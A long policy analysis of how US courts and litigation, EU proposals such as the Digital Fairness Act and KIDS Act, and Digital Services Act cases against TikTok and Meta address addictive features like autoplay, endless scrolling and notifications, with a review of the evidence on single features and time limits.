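In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on the girl's For You page. The Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, allowed part of the case to continue. It reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and that Section 230 covers only information from others.

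In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 shooting at a Black church in Charleston argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, upheld the dismissal of her case. It held that sorting and arranging other people's posts is part of what a publisher does, whether an editor or an algorithm does it. A parent's claim over a recommendation may therefore reach trial in Philadelphia but not in Baltimore. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without answering it.

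Both appeals concerned dangerous content. K.G.M. avoided that problem by blaming features that could hold her attention whatever they showed her. She had some precedent in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. The claim concerned a tool that Snap had built and did not depend on what anybody posted.

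Feeds are harder than speedometers to classify as design or publishing. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* quotes a defender of the design theory who compares social media to a slot machine that knows your favourite games and spins again unless you stop it. Goldman calls the line between design and publishing "illusory", because a feed consists of other people's posts and its features are decisions about how to present them.

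One way to test the distinction is to imagine replacing every video while keeping the features. Autoplay would still start the next clip and notifications would still arrive at night, so a claim about those features could survive. A ranking system only chooses among posts, so a claim about ranking is much harder to separate from the posts it chose. Even a claim about autoplay is not easy to separate from content, since Kleinberg and colleagues argued that autoplay's effects depend on the content it serves.

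Two judges in California handling closely related lawsuits reached different conclusions about which claims could proceed. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 barred private plaintiffs from suing over endless feeds, the lack of default time limits and engagement-maximising algorithms as design defects, although they could sue over weak parental controls and failures to warn. Kuhl let the negligence claims go ahead on a broader basis. Three years later, Meta agreed to daily limits and overnight blocks for teenagers in a settlement with the states in Gonzalez Rogers's court, which gave the states some of what she had ruled private plaintiffs could not win through design-defect claims.

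If appeals courts follow *Anderson*, companies will lose Section 230's protection for their recommendations but will have a stronger claim that the First Amendment protects those recommendations as speech.

### Regulating by lawsuit

Lawsuits let states act without waiting for a legislature. New Mexico applied one general statute to both child-safety claims and a separate privacy case, and it would not have to amend the statute if companies replaced autoplay with a more effective feature. The states also won time limits for teenagers in most of the country within three years of suing. Because a plaintiff has to prove an injury or a deception, a company that can show its product is harmless has a defence it might not have against a blanket ban.

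But a settlement weakens that link to proof, because no court found that a daily time limit would improve teenagers' mental health or that Meta had to offer one. The states and the company negotiated rules for millions of people, including teenagers who are happy with Instagram as it is. Goldman similarly complained that people who benefit from social media had no voice in K.G.M.'s trial. They would at least have had elected representatives in a legislature.

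The law was also slow for K.G.M. She says she started using the platforms compulsively at six, and she was 20 when the jury ruled. A settlement that protects later teenagers comes too late to protect her.

The size of penalties is very hard to predict, partly because it depends on what counts as one violation. In the New Mexico child-safety case, the jury counted 75,000 violations. In the separate privacy case, over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, another jury counted 43,899,720 (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). At the same maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $219 billion. In October 2026 the judge reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Companies can't sensibly plan how much to spend on safety when the possible penalty varies so widely.

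Individual verdicts also don't establish what companies must change. K.G.M.'s jury found the companies negligent but did not specify how long a feed may be or when autoplay must stop. Google could remove autoplay for teenagers and still lose the next case over notifications. The Cobb County Courier put the number of plaintiffs in the California proceedings at about 1,600, including more than 250 school districts. If each won $6 million, the total would be $9.6 billion, but different juries may disagree about similar facts. An appeal could also overturn the verdicts, Goldman said in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*.

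Litigation is therefore best suited to misleading statements about safety, which a court can compare with a company's own records, and to narrow practices such as hiding an off switch. It is a poor way to decide how a feed should rank posts for everyone, because a jury hears about one plaintiff or one state and does not have to choose a better ranking method.

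## The European Union's proposed Digital Fairness Act

American officials have mostly applied general laws to feeds after harm has occurred. The European Commission instead wants consumer law to address the capture of attention explicitly. It published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, on 11 November 2026. This proposal and a separate one for children, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, as Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*.

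Before the Act can become law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the same text, and they can amend the proposal. Neither had taken a position when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared, the day after the proposal was published. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments, refer to a timeline on which the whole Act would bind companies by 2030.

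### A law written for shoppers

The main EU law against unfair selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A directive sets out what member states must achieve, and each state then writes its own law. This one forbids misleading and aggressive practices and includes a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. To challenge anything else, an authority has to show that:

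1. the trader fell short of professional diligence, meaning the care and good faith that consumers can reasonably expect
2. the practice materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to.

A practice distorts behaviour if it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The directive defines such decisions mainly in terms of buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product. Buying a phone because of a false claim about its battery easily fits this definition. It is less clear which decision an app has distorted when someone watches free videos until one in the morning, since they have bought nothing.

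The directive partly covers free services. In 2018 Italy's consumer authority fined Facebook for presenting itself as free without making clear that it earned money from users' data. In 2021 the Commission issued guidance that treats continuing to scroll through a feed as a possible transactional decision, but guidance does not bind courts. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) acknowledges in its opening memorandum that the directive predates the "data and attention economy".

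### When staying counts as a decision

Article 3(3) of the proposal would make it explicit that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, as the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. An authority could then challenge a practice for keeping people watching, without having to show that it led to a purchase.

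This idea fits awkwardly with the two-selves model, in which gripping content carries the user on to the next item without any decision. A company could argue that a viewer who never thought about stopping made no decision for autoplay to distort. But the existing directive's definition of a decision includes deciding not to act, so a court could treat not closing the app as a decision.

The authority would still have to prove distortion. Longer viewing alone would not be enough, because people also watch for longer when the videos get better. The authority would need evidence that the design interfered with viewers' judgement, for example that most of them would have turned autoplay off for the night if asked at noon. EU judges may be open to such evidence. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, which would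 help an argument based on present bias.

The proposal also broadens who counts as a vulnerable consumer. When a practice particularly affects a vulnerable group, authorities can judge it from that group's viewpoint instead of the average consumer's. The directive recognises vulnerability due to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the proposal refers to disability, age and credulity, and adds any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A recently bereaved man who scrolls all night could qualify, but an office worker who is just tired at midnight probably could not, although many people find it hardest to stop when they are tired. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat in the European Parliament, argues that nearly everyone is at risk online, according to Ströbele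 Romero (2026) in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*.

### Manipulative interfaces and targeted advertising

Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but only for online platforms. Article 10 would also cover shops, games and streaming services.

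A new blacklist would ban ten dark patterns outright, so an authority would not have to prove any effect on consumers. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), mentions three of them in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*: fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. All three matter for attention. For example, an app might send a fake notification to bring someone back, or ask her every evening to turn autoplay back on.

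The Commission could add patterns to the list by delegated act, a faster procedure than passing a new law. EU treaties allow this only for "non-essential" parts of a law, so companies may challenge the scope of the power in court. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but think it should cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

Article 12 would forbid advertising that relies on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. For adults, it would forbid advertisers to use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A Commission official told journalists that other personalised advertising would remain a "lawful business model". The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain this ban.

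The article would change little for the best-known feeds, because it exempts online platforms that already have to follow the same limits under the Digital Services Act. It would mainly affect games, news sites and other services. German press publishers called the plans a "dangerous restriction" of their business models, according to epd medien's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

### Article 17 and the off switch

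Article 17 is the provision most directly about attention. Its main requirement is that adults must be able to turn off features that encourage "compulsive" or "excessive" use. Reported examples include autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some chatbot behaviour. The Commission could add more features by delegated act.

Accounts of the rule on notifications differ. Ströbele Romero describes it as covering misleading notifications, while 张, writing about the draft, describes it as covering notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. A notification such as "A video is trending near you" may be true but unrelated to anything the user did, so it might fall under only the second description.

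For adults, a typical video app would probably have to make these changes:

| Feature | Likely change | What the app could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | A visible switch that stops the next video from starting by itself | Autoplay for everyone who leaves the switch alone |
| Endless scrolling | A switch that gives the feed an end, perhaps with a button to load more | An endless feed as the default |
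| Streaks | A way to turn off the count | Streaks for people who like them |
| Notifications | A switch for the kinds the law covers | Messages from friends |
| Ranking by predicted viewing time | Probably none | The same ranking and weights |

If a user turned autoplay off, the blacklist would stop the app from pestering her to turn it back on. Article 29 would also forbid designs that undermine compliance with the new digital rules. Breaking any of those rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. An authority that found an app had no autoplay switch would therefore not need to show that autoplay had harmed anyone or kept anyone watching. The FTC, by contrast, would have to meet all three parts of its unfairness test.

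The proposal would give children stronger protection by barring under-18s from features that encourage compulsive or excessive use unless a parent approves, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). Where the Digital Fairness Act overlaps with the Digital Services Act or the proposed KIDS Act, those laws would take priority.

### Would it cover personalised ranking?

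The features that Ströbele Romero and Domínguez de Olazábal list for Article 17 do not include personalised ranking as such. A video app could therefore offer every required switch and still choose each clip by predicted viewing time.

The Commission had considered going further in early 2025, with options that included letting users opt out of algorithm-driven recommendations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors, as *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report* describes. That resolution has no legal force, but it shows what some members may try to add to the Act.

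Authorities might still regulate ranking in two ways. They could argue under the general test that a particular ranking system distorts people's decisions to stay, but they would need the difficult evidence about judgement described above. Or the Commission could try to add ranking to Article 17 by delegated act. Companies would very likely object that regulating the order of everything people see is an essential political choice, which only Parliament and the Council can make.

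A law that leaves out ranking is easier to apply, since an inspector can quickly check whether an autoplay switch works, but it barely changes companies' incentives. In *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), written before the proposal, Albert, Sax and Helberger argue that addictive design predictably follows from business models driven by engagement. If they are right, companies will keep looking for addictive features that the law does not yet list.

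### Who would enforce it

The Act would be a regulation instead of a directive, so it would apply directly in every member state and replace 27 national versions with one text. It would also let the Commission enforce the rules itself, which it can do only with a law that applies directly. National authorities now enforce consumer law, and a small country's authority may struggle against a company with far more lawyers.

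The Commission would handle infringements widespread across the Union and could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum fine for Meta would be about $12 billion, as much as the guaranteed part of its settlement with the American states. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The Commission would probably fine a company much less than the maximum for a missing switch.

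### What the €13.7 billion includes

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. The EU has about 450 million residents, so that is roughly €30 each. 张 reports that companies would spend €678 million a year on compliance, or about €1.50 per resident. On these figures, the benefits would be about 20 times the costs.

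The estimate covers the whole Act, including rules against subscription traps and hidden fees, so it does not show how much the off switch in Article 17 would achieve. The €678 million includes only what companies would spend to comply, not lost advertising revenue or any enjoyment that users lose.

张 also reports that the assessment puts consumers' savings at €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting lost time. Spread evenly over ten years, that is €8.8 billion a year, which would leave about €4.9 billion a year as the value of time saved. This split is rough, because the assessors may have given later years less weight. The period also begins before the Commission had proposed the law, so if the Act takes full effect only in 2030, consumers will probably save about half as much by 2035.

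The price the assessors put on an hour is not given, and it matters a great deal. Valuing an hour at something like a wage makes sense when someone spends it trying to cancel a subscription, because that hour is almost entirely wasted. An hour of videos that someone would rather have skipped is different, because the viewer enjoyed part of it. Allcott and colleagues estimate 48 minutes of overuse a day at a cost of $4.62 over three weeks, which works out at about $0.28 per extra hour, or very roughly a quarter of a euro.

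Suppose, for the sake of a test, that all €4.9 billion came from people using their phones less. The time limits in their experiment saved 22 minutes a day, or about 134 hours a year. The number of people who would have to cut back that much depends on the price:

| Value of an hour | Hours saved per year | People who would need to save 22 minutes a day | Share of EU residents |
|---|---|---|---|
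| €10 | 0.49 billion | 3.7 million | 0.8% |
| €1 | 4.9 billion | 37 million | 8% |
| €0.25 | 19.6 billion | 146 million | 33% |

If an hour saved is worth €10, a switch that hardly anyone used could justify the estimate. If it is worth €0.25, a third of all residents would have to benefit, which seems very unlikely given that only 1.8% of teenagers turned on Instagram's Take a Break reminders. If 2% of residents saved 22 minutes a day, the gain would be about €12 billion at €10 an hour but only €0.3 billion at €0.25. An autoplay switch may also save less time than the limits in the experiment did.

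The case for the Act as a whole can withstand these doubts because, even if the time were worth nothing, €8.8 billion would still be 13 times the reported compliance costs. The case for Article 17 is much less certain and depends on how many people find and use the switch.

### Off switch or off by default

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the assessors rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

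The worry about business models is weak on its own, since some of the revenue at risk comes from use that people would rather avoid, but the worry about consumers' experience is stronger. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, defended the choice by saying that many adults like these features, such as streaks for exercise and language learning. She added that the switch must be "very visible".

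Domínguez de Olazábal replies that enjoying a service does not mean wanting a company to keep testing how to hold you there longer than you intended. In the Commission's public consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reported that 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules. But people who answer consultations usually care about the subject already, so neither figure shows what Europeans in general want.

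Katarina Barley, a German social democrat in the European Parliament, also wants the features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens, warned a parliamentary committee on 9 November that the off switch would become another "stupid cookie banner". Domínguez de Olazábal fears the same, and expects that irritation with the banners would then become an argument for weakening the law.

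The comparison with cookies is only partly fair. Cookie banners are tiresome because nearly every website shows one, whereas a person uses only a few video apps and could set each of them once. But companies have an incentive to make the choice confusing, and the blacklist would not cover every trick. Virkkunen's example also supports a narrower rule than the one she defends. Someone who wants a streak for her Spanish lessons can easily turn one on, and her preference does not justify leaving autoplay on for everyone else.

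### Too vague, or too easy to satisfy

Companies object that the Act would be too demanding. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, Peters (2026) reports that CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, argues that the new definition of vulnerability is vague and that companies might have to monitor people's behaviour to find out who is in financial distress or has an addiction.

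The privacy objection is weaker than it looks, because under the 2005 directive traders are already expected to foresee effects on vulnerable groups, which does not require identifying the members. A company can expect some of the people playing a casino-style game at 4 a.m. to have a gambling problem without knowing which ones. Articles 12 and 13, on personalised advertising and pricing, also state that traders need not process extra personal data to identify minors or vulnerable people. CCIA Europe's objection to the wording is stronger. The directive mentions misfortunes that impair judgement only in its rules on aggressive practices, and only where the trader knows about them. The proposal appears to extend this to misfortunes the trader could have foreseen, and companies can reasonably ask how far that goes.

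The association also warns that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to turn on two-step login or check privacy settings. This is a valid concern, and lawmakers could easily address it by exempting prompts that protect the user's security or privacy.

Overlap with other laws is harder to resolve. CCIA Europe complains that several authorities would oversee similar practices. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, thinks the Act fits well into existing law and fills gaps in areas such as influencer marketing and AI shopping agents. The rule that other laws take priority should prevent direct conflicts, but lawyers will still argue about when two laws overlap.

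The definition of addictive features has drawn objections too. ITIF objects that "excessive" use could describe reading a good novel. This matters less for features the law names than for any the Commission adds later. TikTok prefers the term "persuasive design" and considers screen time a poor measure of harm, according to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*. It supports requiring companies to assess and reduce the risk of overuse in proportion to their size and audience. Such a duty could cover ranking, which the off switch does not, but companies would make the first judgement about how much use is too much.

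Domínguez de Olazábal worries that the Act would be too easy to satisfy. She asks whether some of the features in Article 17 might already be unlawful as manipulation, and whether a company could defend itself by pointing out that users can switch them off. A clear switch would give the company a reasonable argument that people who kept autoplay on had chosen it, but the argument is weak if most of them never opened the settings. Parliament and the Council could settle the question by stating in the Act that a company that complies with Article 17 can still break Article 10.

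## Rules on interface features, defaults and time limits

The off switch in Article 17 is a fairly mild way to regulate a feature. A legislature worried about autoplay could choose from at least five kinds of rule, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | What it would mean for autoplay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The app warns that autoplay can lengthen sessions | The user, with more information |
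| Off switch | Autoplay runs until the user turns it off | The user, if she finds the switch |
| Off by default | Autoplay stays off until the user turns it on | The user, starting from a different position |
| Ban | No autoplay | The legislature |
| Time limit | The app closes after an hour, whatever its features | The legislature, or a parent if the law allows changes |

The order is approximate, because a time limit that users can dismiss with one tap restricts them less than a ban on autoplay does.

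American states have tried rules near both ends of this scale. In 2025 California passed a law requiring platforms to show minors a health warning from 2027, and Virginia passed one limiting under-16s to an hour a day on each app unless a parent changes the limit. Industry groups have challenged state laws of this kind on free speech grounds. The European Commission is already demanding changes to autoplay and endless scrolling under existing law, and it has proposed stricter rules for children.

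### How the Digital Services Act reaches design

Since 2023, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being. They have to consider how the design of their ranking systems contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Act does not ban autoplay or any other feature said to be addictive.

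Article 28 covers many more companies. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that every platform minors can use, except those run by the smallest firms, must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on what this means. It suggests making minors' accounts private by default and turning off features that can contribute to excessive use. The guidelines are not binding, so a platform can ignore a suggestion if it protects minors adequately in another way.

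This approach requires the authority to prove less than American unfairness law does. Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission can object that a company overlooked a risk or relied on safeguards that don't work, without proving that autoplay made anyone ill.

Enforcement can also work quickly when a company gives in. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later promised not to bring them back to the EU. The Commission made that promise binding 105 days after opening the case. But the rewards were new and easy to give up, unlike the endless feed that TikTok's main app depends on.

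### The proceedings against TikTok

The European Commission opened its main investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and announced preliminary findings on addictive design two years later. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argued that constantly rewarding users with new content puts them in "autopilot mode". This is similar to the two-selves model's description of a viewer who moves on to the next item without deciding anything.

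According to the Commission, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found TikTok's safeguards too weak, because users could easily dismiss the time-management tools and parental controls took time and skill to set up.

The Commission said that TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommender system. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. On that figure, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings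 a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The European Commission issued further preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and on 6 November, on "rabbit holes". The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the For You feed recommends, and the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* warns that this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

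*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examined TikTok's own 2025 risk report. TikTok grouped extended use, repeated exposure to similar videos, social comparison and dangerous challenges into one category and rated the category as a whole, at medium-high risk before safeguards and medium risk after them. Its main safeguard against repetition is software that avoids showing many similar videos in a row on themes that are harmless in one video but may become a problem in quantity. TikTok did not report how much repetition the software allows.

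To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software that limits repetition deals with videos that break no rule. TikTok could remove every prohibited video within a minute and still show a lonely teenager five permitted videos about loneliness in a row. Isola also points out that TikTok measured its tools for users by how many people adopted them rather than by their effects. A better test would be whether the safeguards reduce how often, and for how long, users are shown such runs of videos.

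### The proceedings against Meta

On 10 July 2026 the Commission announced similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook, naming the same four kinds of feature. It said that Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and had not considered how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) also criticises the safeguards. It says that teenagers could easily dismiss even the time tools that Meta had turned on by default, that parental controls needed technical knowledge and effort, and that tips on a separate "safety centre" page did not seem to reduce the risk enough.

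The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". The announcement does not limit these changes to minors. Four months later, in the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission declined to propose the same default for all companies. It could defend the difference by arguing that the largest platforms create larger risks, but it would find it harder to explain why an adult needs these features off by default on Instagram and only an off switch on a smaller video app.

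Meta can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. The Commission imposed no penalty with its July announcement. Neither Meta nor TikTok appears to have received a final decision on addictive design by early December 2026, more than two years after both investigations began. In its settlement with the US states, Meta agreed to daily limits and overnight blocks for American teenagers, but the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll.

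Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Commission's Meta findings contestable and says the decision is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. An explanatory recital in the Digital Services Act mentions interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", but the binding articles do not use the term "addictive design". Meta could argue that Article 35 lets a company choose its own safeguards, so the Commission cannot insist on a particular default. The Commission could reply that the changes it listed are only examples, and that Meta may choose others if it can show that they work. The outcome would then depend on evidence about what each safeguard achieves, and Meta has more of that evidence than anyone else.

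### The proposed KIDS Act

The Commission proposed a more direct approach for children, the EU KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. The act would set age limits for accounts and turn parts of the Article 28 guidelines into binding rules. Parliament and the Council can still amend the proposal before it becomes law. A separate American bill with the same initials has passed the House of Representatives.

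| Age | Access to social networks and video-sharing platforms |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account. From age 3, a child may use video services designed for younger children through a parent's account, for up to an hour a day and without recommendations or search |
| 13 and 14 | An account that a parent sets up and supervises, for up to an hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | An account of their own, with protective design |
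| 18 and over | No restrictions under this Act |

The EU rule would require that parents of 13- and 14-year-olds be able to approve new contacts and limit how many contacts their children have. Parents could shorten the one-hour limit but not extend it, according to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. Virginia lets parents raise its limit, but the EU rule would override a parent who thinks 90 minutes is fine during the holidays, although the usual argument for such laws is that they help parents.

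The one-hour daily limit applies to each service separately, so a 13-year-old with accounts on four apps could spend four hours a day on them without breaking it. Allcott and colleagues found that adults who left Instagram didn't measurably reduce their total time on apps, so some children might use several apps for an hour each. A limit across all apps would prevent this, but the phone's operating system or some central service would have to track how long a child spends on each one.

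The age limit would apply to services with at least one risky feature, such as livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling or a design that encourages heavy use. Dreyer observes that every large platform has at least one of these. A company that removed all of them could in principle admit younger children, which would give it a commercial reason to build a calmer service. The Act does not cover messaging services, where much of the unwanted contact with minors happens. The age limit also does not cover videos that people can watch without an account, as on YouTube.

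Teenagers old enough for an account would still have protection until 18. Article 9 would forbid social networks and video platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire lists autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and mechanisms that make minors return regularly or lose a benefit, which would cover most streaks. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* adds notifications during sleeping hours and recommendation feeds based on profiling, so the proposal would restrict ranking for minors as well as interface features.

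Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the Act would reverse the burden of proof, requiring platforms to show that they are safe by design. LaCasse reports that platforms would submit compliance plans and have new products independently audited, and that the Commission would finish investigations within 90 days. Accounts differ on which companies these duties cover. LaCasse describes them as rules for very large platforms, while Dreyer finds no exemption from the age limit for small or new services, and Galissaire expects national authorities to supervise some of the companies.

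The maximum fine would be 6% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, or about 22 days' worth. Australia's maximum fine for breaking its under-16 rule is A$49.5 million, according to Slaughter and May, which is less than two hours of Meta's revenue.

The European Parliament may push for stricter rules. It passed a resolution in November 2025 by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025). Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* reports that members wanted to ban the most harmful addictive practices for minors and turn off other addictive features by default. They also suggested making senior managers personally liable for serious and persistent violations.

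### Tests of single features

*An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on autoplay. The researchers had some of 76 Netflix users turn autoplay off while the others watched as usual. Those without autoplay watched less per day and in shorter sessions. This supports the idea that a pause gives people a chance to stop, though the sample was small and the study did not measure mental health.

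The result may not carry over to short videos. Autoplay on Netflix removes the only decision between two episodes, whereas a TikTok clip usually repeats until the viewer swipes to the next one, so viewers already act every few seconds and still keep going. Turning off autoplay on TikTok might change little, and a rule requiring the feed to end might do more. Researchers have tested endless scrolling on its own much less than whole services or rankings, although regulators in Europe and North America list it first among the features they object to.

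A stronger rule on notifications can be worse than a weaker one. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary notifications with hourly batches, three batches a day and none at all in a two-week trial with 237 people. It reported that people who received three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive and less stressed, while those who received none gained little and became more anxious about missing something. *Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) found that disabling notifications for a week didn't reduce screen time or how often people checked their phones. A rule that grouped notifications, or silenced them overnight, therefore has better support than a complete ban.

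Adding a short delay also seems to help people who want it. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) studied 280 users of an app that pauses briefly when they try to open another app and lets them change their mind. They gave up on opening the other app 36% of the time, and over six weeks they tried to open it 37% less often. But all of them had chosen to install the tool, and people who have a pause imposed on them may just get annoyed and tap through it.

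### Do defaults stick?

Evidence from other fields suggests that defaults can have large effects. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, although results varied widely. Many of those choices come up once, like joining a pension scheme, whereas a viewer whose video stops at midnight has to choose again every night, when she most wants another episode. If she gives in once and turns autoplay back on, it stays on permanently.

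How hard a setting is to change may therefore matter as much as its default. The TikTok prompt in Kentucky's lawsuit allegedly cut teenagers' use by about 1.4%, while the stricter limits that Allcott and colleagues tested cut adults' use by 16%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because those adults chose their own limits and had help setting them, but the difference fits the Commission's complaint that users can easily dismiss the existing tools, including those on by default.

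Regulators could use a delay to discourage impulsive choices while leaving the decision to the user. For example, a law could turn autoplay off by default and let adults turn it on at any time, with the change taking effect the next morning. Someone who wanted autoplay for a lecture series would have to wait only one night, but nobody could turn it on impulsively at midnight and use it straight away.

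### China's limits on gaming

The largest test of a compulsory time limit took place in China, where the government told game companies in November 2019 to limit under-18s to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) studied the effect in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They used automatically collected records of more than seven billion hours of play, so they did not rely on children admitting how long they had played.

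The researchers counted play on an account as heavy in any week when the account was used for more than four hours a day on six days. An account was 1.14 times as likely to meet that definition after the rule as before. Because the researchers had decided in advance to treat only a doubling as meaningful, they concluded only that there was no credible sign of a fall in heavy play, not that the rule had made it more common.

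The data did not identify players' ages, which limits what this shows about children. Suppose minors made up 20% of heavy players and the rule halved heavy play among them. The total would fall by 10%, and a small rise among adults could hide it. The measure would also miss a child who cut her play from three hours a day to 90 minutes, because she had never counted as a heavy player. The records covered only some games, so other companies may have enforced the rule more strictly.

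The study is still good evidence against expecting a large, visible fall in heavy use from a national limit. Children could borrow an adult's account, as some Australian teenagers have done. The data do not cover the tighter limit China introduced in 2021, which allows an hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and holidays. South Korea tried a narrower rule in 2011, barring under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018) found no lasting reduction in adolescents' internet use and no meaningful gain in sleep, and the country abandoned the rule in 2021.

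### Fixed rules and flexible duties

Supporters of fixed rules can point to the slow progress of the Digital Services Act cases. An inspector can open an app with a test account and see within minutes whether autoplay is off. The Commission needed two years, internal documents and experts on behavioural addiction to reach even preliminary findings on whether a company's safeguards are "effective". Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues for clear, binding rules on design instead of more tinkering. Fixed rules also benefit companies, which know in advance what they may build.

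But a company can obey a clear rule and still defeat its purpose. If the law requires a feed to end, the app can put a large "more" button at the bottom, and most people may press it without thinking. If the law bans streaks, the app can offer a weekly badge. The Commission could update its list of features, but each update takes time and companies test new designs every week. A general duty like Article 35 is better suited to new designs, because a company has to deal with the risk whatever the feature is called.

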